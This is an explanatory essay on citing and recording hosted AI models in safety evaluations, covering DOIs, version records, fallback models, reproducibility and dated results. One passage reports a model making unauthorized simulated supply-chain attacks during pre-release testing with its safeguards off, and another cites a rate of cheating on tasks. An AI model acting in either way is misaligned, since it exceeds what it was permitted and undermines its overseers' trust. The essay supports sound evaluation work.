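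The provider could instead keep the weights and register only a description that includes their hash. If a dispute arose years later, an auditor could visit the provider, hash the preserved weights and compare the result with the registered value. A match would show that the provider still had the registered weights, but not that it had served them to customers. Showing that would require attestation.

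Evaluators can register their evaluation of a closed model, though not the model itself. They can deposit their prompts, saved answers, settings and dates in an archive such as Zenodo, which gives the deposit a DOI. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the archive can restrict access to them. The DOI keeps working after the provider retires the model.

SciCrunch, an independent registry, lists ChatGPT, for example, as RRID:SCR_023775 and recommends citing it as "ChatGPT" followed by that number. The entry describes ChatGPT as a "sibling model to InstructGPT", a model from 2022. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times since then, so the citation identifies the product but not the system that evaluators tested.

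Katz and colleagues recommend citing such an entry only when no published record of the software itself exists. They also warn against giving software a second identifier without linking it to the first, because unlinked identifiers make credit harder to trace. Hosted models could easily end up with duplicate identifiers. If an evaluator, a cloud company and a registry each made an entry for Claude Opus 5, readers might think the entries described three different models. A registry would also depend on the provider for most of its information, though it could gather its own evidence by testing the endpoint regularly.

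Some models that run over a network have DOIs. *FAIR principles for AI models*, a paper on analyzing X-ray studies of materials, describes models that the researchers published through DLHub, a repository for scientific machine learning. Each model has a DOI, and users can download it or send requests to a copy on a supercomputer. Its description can still be found even if the model is gone. Because the researchers deposited the files, a user who doubts the hosted copy can download the model and compare the answers, which users cannot do with Claude or GPT.

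### What type of thing to register

Whoever registers a DOI with DataCite must choose a general type for the object. When DataCite updated its list in March 2026, it added posters and presentations but no type for AI models. DataCite's *resourceTypeGeneral* defines several types that might fit:

| Type | DataCite's definition, shortened | Fit for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A conceptual, mathematical or visual representation of real objects or processes | Poor, despite the name |
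| Software | A computer program, as source code or in compiled form | Good for one snapshot |
| Service | An organized system that supplies a function to end users | Good for an endpoint |
| Instrument | A device or tool used to obtain, measure or analyze data | Useful only as an analogy |

DataCite intends "Model" for things like a 3D model or a description of a chain of reactions in biology. One of its examples is a modeled description of "different aspects of languages", which could be stretched to cover a language model, but most readers would probably find the entry confusing.

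DataCite's "Software" type suits the weights together with the code that runs them, although the weights themselves are numbers that a program uses, not a program. "Service" suits everything around them. Its definition of a service includes staff, and the people who update a classifier or change a system prompt do affect what users get. A provider could sensibly register each snapshot as software and the endpoint as a service, then link the two records. It could also write "language model snapshot" in the free-text label next to the general type.

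A less obvious candidate is "InteractiveResource", which DataCite uses for things that people have to interact with, including "query/response portals". This type fits a chatbot well but does not describe what is behind it.

The choice of type will matter less than the details in the record. DataCite (2026) says its metadata is mainly for citing and finding research, and isn't meant to replace the specialized descriptions people need to understand and reuse something. A DataCite record can hold a model's name, version and dates, but a safety evaluator would still need a separate document for the classifiers and default settings.

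### Two precedents for citing things that change

Researchers often use databases that grow or change. For example, a network of weather stations may add readings every hour and correct old ones when someone finds a faulty sensor. The Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing, recommends a method for citing such data. The database keeps every old value and records when it was current. When a researcher extracts some data, the system saves the query and the exact time, and gives the query a persistent identifier. A later reader can follow the identifier and rerun the query on the database as it stood at that time. The system also saves a hash of the result, so the reader can confirm that the rerun returned the same data.

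For a hosted model, the query would be the model ID, prompt and settings. An evaluator can record these with a timestamp, but citing a timestamped query works for databases only because they keep their earlier versions. Providers don't let customers send requests to last July's configuration, so the timestamp is useful only if someone has published a list of changes to check it against. OpenAI's announcement about gpt-realtime-mini serves this purpose for one snapshot change, and Anthropic's help page does so for one biology classifier. There is no public list for most changes to routing or serving software.

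A team can hash its saved answers to prove later that nobody has edited them, but it can't expect a new run to give the same hash.

Laboratories have a different version of this problem because an instrument's condition changes while its identity stays the same. Helmholtz's *Update Instrument identification for DataCite schema 4.5* describes the "Instrument" type as the new standard way to identify scientific instruments in DataCite records, and links to the record for DOI 10.5442/ni000024. According to DataCite, such a record should represent an individual device, not its design. Two reflectometers (devices that measure reflected radiation) of the same make would therefore have different DOIs.

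If a laboratory replaces a worn detector in a reflectometer, the instrument can keep its DOI, and a paper can give the DOI with the date of the measurement. A reader who suspects the old detector can then check that date against the laboratory's maintenance records. An endpoint is more like this instrument than like a release of ordinary software, because it stays in service while its owner replaces its parts. If the endpoint had one stable identifier and a public maintenance log, it would not need a new identifier every time the provider changed a classifier.

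Laboratories check instruments for drift by measuring reference samples with known properties. An outside group could check the provider's log in a similar way, by regularly publishing results from a monitor like the one described by Leshin and colleagues. An unexplained jump in the results would show that the log was incomplete.

### What a DOI would add

If OpenAI registered a DOI for GPT-6 Astra, the DOI would fix a description of the model, but the company could still change the system, including the classifiers around the model. With the DOI, a reader in 2035 could learn which company made the model, when it was available and what came before and after it, even if the company's website had changed completely. Once the model was retired, the landing page could become a tombstone page giving the retirement date. A DOI would also distinguish releases that share a name.

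The benefit depends on what the provider records. A landing page with only a name and a launch date would be little better than the model ID. Adding the hash of the weights and a dated list of safeguards would make the page a public commitment by the provider, which others could later compare with attested hashes, monitoring results or an auditor's findings.

The provider would also have to decide which changes deserve a new version DOI. Issuing one for every small update could leave readers with hundreds of nearly identical records, judging by the many fingerprints in Ristea and Mavroudis's survey. But if only new weights received a DOI, updates like Fable 5's August classifier would be missed. A workable compromise would be to issue version DOIs for snapshots and record all other changes in a dated log.

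A DOI could also mislead readers. Many associate DOIs with archived papers and data, and might assume that an archive holds a copy of the model. The landing page would need to state that no copy is available and that the provider can change the rest of the served system.

### Authorship and credit

Researchers who cite software are supposed to credit everyone who contributed to it, which is hardly possible for a company's AI model. Hundreds of employees may have worked on the model, and companies don't usually publish a list of authors as an open-source project can. Katz and colleagues recommend naming the company when a commercial program's authors are unknown, so a citation of GPT-6 Astra would list OpenAI as the author.

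This is a poor way to credit the people who did the work, but it suits a safety evaluation. Readers who learn that a model gives harmful answers mainly want to know who is responsible for the model and who can fix it. A citation in a critical study also does little to reward the company.

A hosted model's developer and its host can share responsibility for how it behaves. If an outside host compresses an open-weight model and the compressed copy refuses fewer dangerous requests, naming only the developer would be unfair. A DataCite record can name contributors as well as creators, and DataCite describes how the roles "Distributor" and "HostingInstitution" apply to software. The record could list the developer as the model's creator and the other company as its host. The same distinction would help with Claude on Amazon's cloud, where two companies control different parts of the service.

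A model also depends on less visible contributions from open-source software, the people who wrote its training text and the workers who rated its answers. Katz and colleagues discuss "transitive credit", in which some of the credit for a result passes to the software and data behind the cited work, but they leave it outside the scope of citation. It would be impossible to apply in full to closed models, because outsiders don't know everything that went into them.

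Many papers cite a system card instead of the model. This credits the description and its authors, just as citing an article about a program does. It can also leave the tested model unclear, because one card may cover several models, as Anthropic's does for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and the company may revise the card later. Katz and colleagues quote old guidance that recommends citing a paper about a program "in addition to" the program itself. Evaluators could do the same with system cards, giving one reference for the model and another for the dated card.

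The year of publication doesn't help much to identify a model. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in 2026, so "Anthropic, 2026" could mean any of them. For software with several releases in one year, DataCite suggests using other metadata or the landing page to show which is the newest. But a reader of an old safety study needs to know which release the team tested, so the citation has to include the version.

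Someone who looks up a model should also be able to find its safety results, and registered identifiers make this possible. Suppose the provider in the invented example has a DOI for its snapshot, and the first team deposits its 500 answers under another DOI. The team can link to the snapshot's DOI in the metadata for its deposit without asking the provider for permission. A search service that reads these links could then list the 4% result beside the model, along with the second team's 7% if that team had linked to the same snapshot.

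In March 2026, DataCite added a relation called "Other" for such links and a field for more information about the relation. The team could use the field to explain that its deposit is a safety evaluation of the model, which a general relation such as "References" wouldn't show.

These links are only as precise as the identifiers. If both teams linked to SciCrunch's entry for ChatGPT, their results would appear alongside those of every other ChatGPT study since 2022. If they linked to a DOI for a whole family of models, a reader might attribute an old failure to a release that no longer has it. If the provider has registered nothing, a team can link only to a web page that the provider may later change or remove, so the team's own deposit has to fully describe what was tested.

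## Recording and citing the system tested

Few closed models, if any, have a DOI, so evaluators have to describe the tested system themselves. Readers then depend on the details the evaluators choose to publish.

### What recent evaluations tell readers

Four publications from late 2026 show how different organizations record and cite the systems they test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports the developer's tests of its own models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the UK government, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to biology questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public website with results from 17 safety benchmarks.

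The table shows the information given on the opening page of each, or in the abstract for AISI. The last column lists what a careful reader should look for in the fuller documents.

| Publication | Models | Date | Safeguards | Details to look up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Published November 17, with a change log | Covered in their own chapter | Model ID, test dates, settings and fallback for each test |
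| AISI's cyber report | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Published December 1 | Cyber safeguards disabled | Model IDs, test dates, settings |
| SecureBio's tracking | Models from ten developers | Tests from October 6 to November 5 | Their effect is part of what the test measures | Model IDs, settings, fallback |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Product names, such as GPT-6.2 Astra | A measurement date on each chart | Tested directly by two of the benchmarks on the front page | Model IDs, settings, fallback |

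With OpenAI's current naming, a reader can guess the model ID from the product name. But the name doesn't show whether the evaluator used the public service, an early version or a copy with some safeguards turned off. AISI deals with this well by warning in its abstract that its results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment, so people who read only the abstract still see the limitation.

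A team may finish testing weeks before its report comes out, so readers need the test dates, rather than the publication date, to compare a result with a provider's list of changes. SecureBio and Gray Swan give their test dates.

Gray Swan's suggested citation for its tracker has no date, although the tracker changes. The changelog for December 2, for example, lists new results for one model and updates to charts. Someone who cites the tracker for GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate of cheating on tasks should include the model, the benchmark, the measurement date and the date they read the page.

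### Models tested before release

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a safety test run before the model's public release. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity evaluation to complete and watched for unauthorized attacks, including supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on. It found that the model made unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so no real attacks took place. It also turned off the model's cyber classifiers because they might have blocked the behavior it wanted to measure.

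No public model ID identifies a system tested before release or with safeguards disabled. A pre-release tester typically receives a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training), and the developer may train the model further before releasing it. The public service also has its classifiers on. Even after release, an ID such as gpt-6-astra refers to a different configuration from one that AISI tests with safeguards disabled.

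Let *s*₀ be the configuration tested before release and *i* the public ID. In the earlier notation, a finding about the weights applies to the released model if *w*(*s*₀) = *w*(*r*(*i*; *c*)) wherever people use that ID. The developer can check this by comparing hashes, but outsiders can't.

An evaluator who tests a pre-release checkpoint should record the developer's internal label for it, the dates of access and the safeguards that were off. The public can't use the label to reach the model, but a regulator could later ask the developer to match it to a saved file. The evaluator should also ask the developer to state in writing whether the weights changed before release, and to give a hash if possible. Without such a statement, the report should call the tested system "a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra" rather than "GPT-6 Astra".

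After release, the evaluator can repeat part of the test on the public service. A similar result would be somewhat reassuring, but a lower rate of harmful behavior would be hard to interpret because the safeguards alone might explain it.

### An attempt to rerun published studies

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, examined how much a missing model version affects attempts to repeat a study. They collected 85 papers with language-model experiments from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run, often after repairs.

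The researchers ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the cost reached $500. They reweighted their own results at random 10,000 times to estimate the range of results each study would normally give. They counted an original figure as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of that range.

| Task in the original study | Did it give an exact model version? | Result of the reruns |
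|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | No | From Python, 46% to 55% success instead of 79.9% |
| Summarizing code | No | No figure matched |
| Writing regular expressions (search patterns) | In the paper, but not in the code | 5 of 26 figures matched |
| Finding security flaws in code | No | About two-thirds of figures matched |
| Extracting structure from log files | Yes | 25 of 32 figures matched |

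They reproduced none of the studies in full. They judged the security and log-file studies partly reproducible, and the other three not reproducible.

The translation study identified its model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a snapshot, gpt-4-0613. They also had to rebuild the environment that runs the translated programs. The drop from 79.9% to about 52% might come from a different snapshot, the rebuilt environment or an error in the original work, and there isn't enough published detail to determine which.

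Even the two partial successes need some caution. In one configuration of the security study, precision ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. With a range that wide, an original figure could easily match the new results and still be a poor guide to the next run.

The only study in the table that reported its model version in full also did best, but five studies are far too few to show that this was the reason. Angermeir and colleagues looked for features associated with success and found none. Their summary of the five studies also lists an exact version for the code-summary study, which contradicts their earlier explanation that neither the paper nor the code gave one.

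Missing files were a bigger problem than missing model versions. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had files too incomplete to recover. Eight papers identified the model only by a term such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM", and just 29 reported the temperature. Of the 18 papers that looked usable, ten didn't specify an exact model version in their code, and four or five depended on models that OpenAI had since retired.

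The conferences' quality checks hadn't prevented this. Reviewers had given some of the papers a badge for reusable materials, but about a year later half of those materials didn't meet the badge's requirements. One paper had a lesser badge, for available materials, but its link no longer worked because the repository had expired. Storing the materials in an archive with a DOI would have been safer.

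These studies were about programming, not safety, and all the reruns used OpenAI's models. Still, a safety team that publishes a model's common name and a link to its code relies on the same two things that failed here.

### What guidelines and laws ask for

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes et al., 2025) separates what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do. Zhu and Zhang's checklist for preregistered evaluations covers what happened during the test in more detail.

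| Detail | Baltes and colleagues | Zhu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version required | The ID requested, every ID returned and the level of snapshot identity |
| Date | Required | The time before and after each request |
| Settings | Required if the researchers chose them, recommended if they kept the defaults | Whether the service accepted, rejected or ignored each important setting |
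| Fingerprint | Recommended | Whether it was missing, changing or stable during the test |
| Prompts | Required, usually in supplementary files | The exact text of every request |

Baltes and colleagues give a short example that covers most of this. It lists the model (GPT-4, version 0125-Preview, on Microsoft's Azure service), four settings, the date of the experiment and the system fingerprint. They acknowledge that a fingerprint can only reveal a change, since nobody can ask the provider to return to an earlier fingerprint.

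They also want researchers to describe each model's role separately. One benchmark they cite used GPT-4o to write the questions, tested nine models and used o3-mini to grade the answers. Similarly, a team that uses Petri for safety tests, as AISI has, needs to identify the models that simulate the environment, because changing them could alter how the tested model behaves.

Baltes and colleagues tell reviewers to treat a missing version as a minor correction that rarely justifies rejecting a paper. Michaelov and colleagues are stricter about closed models and would let reviewers reject a paper that ignores the versioning problem. Researchers can add a missing version later only if they kept the information. If they used an alias and saved only the answers, they may be unable to find out which snapshot responded.

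Neither set of advice is specific to safety. A reader could not learn from the exact version and settings whether a classifier blocked half the requests, and Zhu and Zhang's items on model identity don't cover safeguards. Safety evaluators should add the state of the safeguards and the number of fallbacks to whichever list they use.

According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the EU's AI Act requires developers to document a model's architecture, training and data governance, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires them to disclose substantial modifications. Evaluators could check their results against the date of a disclosed modification, but how useful this is depends on what counts as substantial. Retraining a model probably would count. It is less clear whether an update like the one to Fable 5's biology classifier would, even though it could greatly change a refusal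 rate.

A developer's documents also can't show which configuration answered one evaluator's requests on a particular afternoon. For that, the evaluator needs a separate record.

### A record of the 500-request test

Suppose the first team in the invented example had tested Example-Pro, a hosted model from Example Lab, with fallback turned on. A useful record might look like this, with all the details invented:

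| Field | First team's entry | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested ID | example-pro-2026-03-01 | Shows which model the team meant to test |
| IDs returned | example-pro-2026-03-01 (200 responses), example-lite-2025-11-10 (300 responses) | Shows which models answered |
| Provider and region | Example Lab's API, EU region, standard account | Other hosts, regions and accounts may have different safeguards |
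| Dates | June 1, 2026, 09:00 to 11:30 UTC | Lets readers check the provider's announcements |
| Settings | Temperature 1, limit of 1,000 tokens, reasoning left at its default of "medium" | Defaults can change later |
| System prompt and tools | None | Either could change how often the model refuses |
| Safeguards | Standard, with the biology classifier announced on May 12 | Separates the weights from the product |
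| Fallback | Provider's default, used for 300 requests | Explains why two models answered |
| Grading | Two people, using the deposited instructions | Another grader might count differently |
| Evaluation code | Version DOI 10.1234/co12-de34 | Identifies the release that ran the test |
| Prompts and raw answers | DOI 10.1234/ef56-gh78 | Lets others regrade and compare individual answers |

The team should save the returned ID for every response, because fallback can affect some requests and not others. It also needs to check which part of the response the ID comes from. In the part that marks a fallback, Anthropic gives the fully resolved ID of the model that took over, but identifies the requested model only by the name the customer sent. If that name is an alias, it doesn't show which model the alias resolved to.

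Checking a service's settings is more reliable than relying on its documentation. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a service handled a setting differently from its documentation. One service exceeded a limit on answer length 39-fold. Another rejected a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6. A paper that lists only the intended settings could therefore describe the test incorrectly.

The team's own software can cause the same problem. In one of Zhu and Zhang's runs, an option that should have turned off the model's reasoning never reached the provider. All 100 responses hit the length limit and were useless. They recommend saving the exact request that left the computer, along with the unmodified response, the times and the number of retries.

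Retries can bias a result. A script that resends each refused request until the model answers may find harmful answers that a single attempt would have missed. That may be a reasonable way to imitate a persistent attacker, but the result isn't comparable with one from a test that allows a single attempt. The team should also keep failed requests in the record and decide beforehand how to count them.

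Some fields will be impossible to fill. For example, few providers publish a version number for their classifiers. Writing "not disclosed" is better than leaving the field out, because the reader then knows that the team looked. Zhu and Zhang likewise count "unmeasured" as an answer in their checklist.

The raw answers may be the most valuable part of the record. Sarkar measured some models more than once and compared two reasonable rules for combining the results. Switching rules changed four of the eight rows in the results table and moved the overall figure by about seven percentage points. Other researchers can check such choices only if they have the saved outputs.

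### Explaining the second team's result

Six months later, the second team sends the same 500 requests to the same model ID. It uses the first team's code, settings and grading instructions, and keeps the same kind of record. The results are:

| Who answered | First team, June | Second team, December |
|---|---|---|
| example-pro-2026-03-01 | 2 harmful of 200 | 2 harmful of 200 |
| Fallback model | 18 harmful of 300 (example-lite-2025-11-10) | 33 harmful of 300 (example-mid-2026-07-15) |
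| Total | 20 of 500 (4%) | 35 of 500 (7%) |

Readers can see from the returned IDs that the requested model produced the same number of harmful answers both times and that the provider had switched to a different fallback model. Without the IDs, one model's rate of harmful answers would appear to have nearly doubled.

The switch is now the most likely explanation, though the record doesn't prove it. If the 300 answers in each test were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 18 versus 33 about 3% of the time. The second team can test this explanation by sending the 300 requests directly to both fallback models, if the old one is still available. It can also compare the saved answers to check whether the classifier sent the same requests to a fallback model in both tests.

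Teams can prevent some of this confusion when they design a test by naming their own fallback models, so they know which ones can answer. A team that wants to measure what ordinary customers get should probably keep the provider's default instead and record the result.

### Citations for four kinds of system

All of this is too much for a reference list. Smith et al. distinguish a citation, which identifies the software that mattered to a result, from a provenance record, which covers every step that led to it. The citation can therefore be short and point to the record.

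They recommend that a citation label the item as software and give its version. If the software has no version number or release date, authors can give the date they downloaded it. Nobody downloads a hosted model, so the closest equivalent is the date of the test.

The following citations use invented names and identifiers. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that each system gave 20 harmful answers to the 500 requests and that none used fallback.

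For open weights that the team ran on its own computer:

> Example Lab (2026). *Example-7B* (Version 1.0) [Software: Model Weights]. DOI 10.1234/ab12-cd34. SHA-256 of weights: a41d08b2…

A reader can obtain the weights and check that they match the team's. If the reader also copies the precision, template and other conditions from the team's record, the same requests should give a rate close to 4%. The reader can't assume that a company's hosted version of Example-7B would give the same rate.

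For a fixed snapshot on the developer's service:

> Example Lab (2026). *Example-Pro* (Snapshot example-pro-2026-03-01) [Software: Hosted Model]. Example Lab API, EU region. Tested June 1, 2026. Test record: DOI 10.1234/ef56-gh78.

If Example Lab has promised not to change the weights behind the ID, a reader who trusts the company can apply the result to later uses of those weights under similar conditions. The 4% is also a reasonable first estimate for the service as a whole, but a reader should check whether the safeguards have changed since June 1. If a fallback model had answered some requests, as in the previous example, it would need its own entry in the reference list.

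For an alias, when the provider doesn't disclose the snapshot behind it:

> Example Lab (n.d.). *Example-Pro* (Alias example-pro-latest; snapshot not disclosed) [Software: Hosted Model]. Example Lab API, EU region. Tested June 1, 2026, 09:00–11:30 UTC. Test record: DOI 10.1234/jk90-lm12.

This citation supports only the claim that the service behind the alias gave 20 harmful answers that morning. It includes the exact hours in case Example Lab later announces when it moved the alias, which might let a reader work out the snapshot. The team should use this form only as a last resort. If the responses contained a snapshot ID, the citation should give that ID, and the record should mention the alias.

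For a consumer app:

> Example Lab (n.d.). *Example Chat* (Web app, "Pro" mode; model version not disclosed) [Software: Online Service]. Free account, Germany. Tested June 1, 2026. Test record: DOI 10.1234/np34-qr56.

Here the 4% describes what someone with a free account in Germany could have received that day. It is weak evidence about the model alone, since the app adds its own system prompt and may give different users different versions. But for a parent or a consumer agency, this could be the most relevant of the four tests, because it measured the product people use. The team should save complete conversations and note whether the app's memory of earlier chats was on, because with memory on, one request could affect the answer to the next.

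An author who later quotes any of these results should cite the team's report or test record as well as the model. The model's entry identifies what the team tested, but readers also need to know where to check the team's finding of 4%.

### Results as dated observations

The citations for hosted models all include a test date, which an ordinary software citation doesn't need. The date reflects the view that a result from a hosted model is an observation made at a particular time. Zhu and Zhang's lowest level of snapshot identity reflects the same view. Sarkar recommends publishing a measurement date with any ranking of models.

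SecureBio has evidence that the test date can matter even over a few weeks. Experts sorted the 542 biology prompts in its BioTIER benchmark into three groups: topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and harmless or borderline questions that anyone should be able to ask. SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly and publishes separate scores for refusing hazardous prompts and answering benign ones.

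Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most models' scores hardly changed, but one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Quoting the October score a month later would have made the model look much more restrictive than it was, even though the score was a correct measurement of the system in October.

A serious objection to treating results as covering only the hours of the test is that they could be of little help to the people who have to make decisions, even if evaluators kept perfect records. A hospital that wants to buy access to a model mainly wants to know what the service will do next year, and a regulator who issues a certificate has the same need.

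The objection is right that a date alone isn't enough to judge how long to rely on a result. But a town can still use a June test of its drinking water in July, because it knows something about how quickly the water can change and will test again. Repeated benchmarks can similarly help us learn how quickly hosted models change. SecureBio's first month suggests that sudden jumps are uncommon but can be large, although one month is too short to establish how often they happen.

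A decision-maker can also check an old result before using it. The hospital could confirm that the snapshot ID still works, read the provider's announcements since the test, and resend a sample of the original requests. With 100 prompts, it would usually notice a change like the one from 37% to 57%, but it would probably miss a change from 4% to 7%. If that smaller difference mattered, it would need a larger sample.

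Rechecking works much less well when the harm is rare but severe. If a model gives dangerous help with a weapon once in 100,000 requests, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain no such answer, even if the risk has grown tenfold. For decisions about such risks, a regulator would need the provider to report changes to the weights and safeguards as they happen, ideally with attestation. A new full evaluation could then follow each important change, so the regulator would not have to guess from the last one's age whether it still applied.
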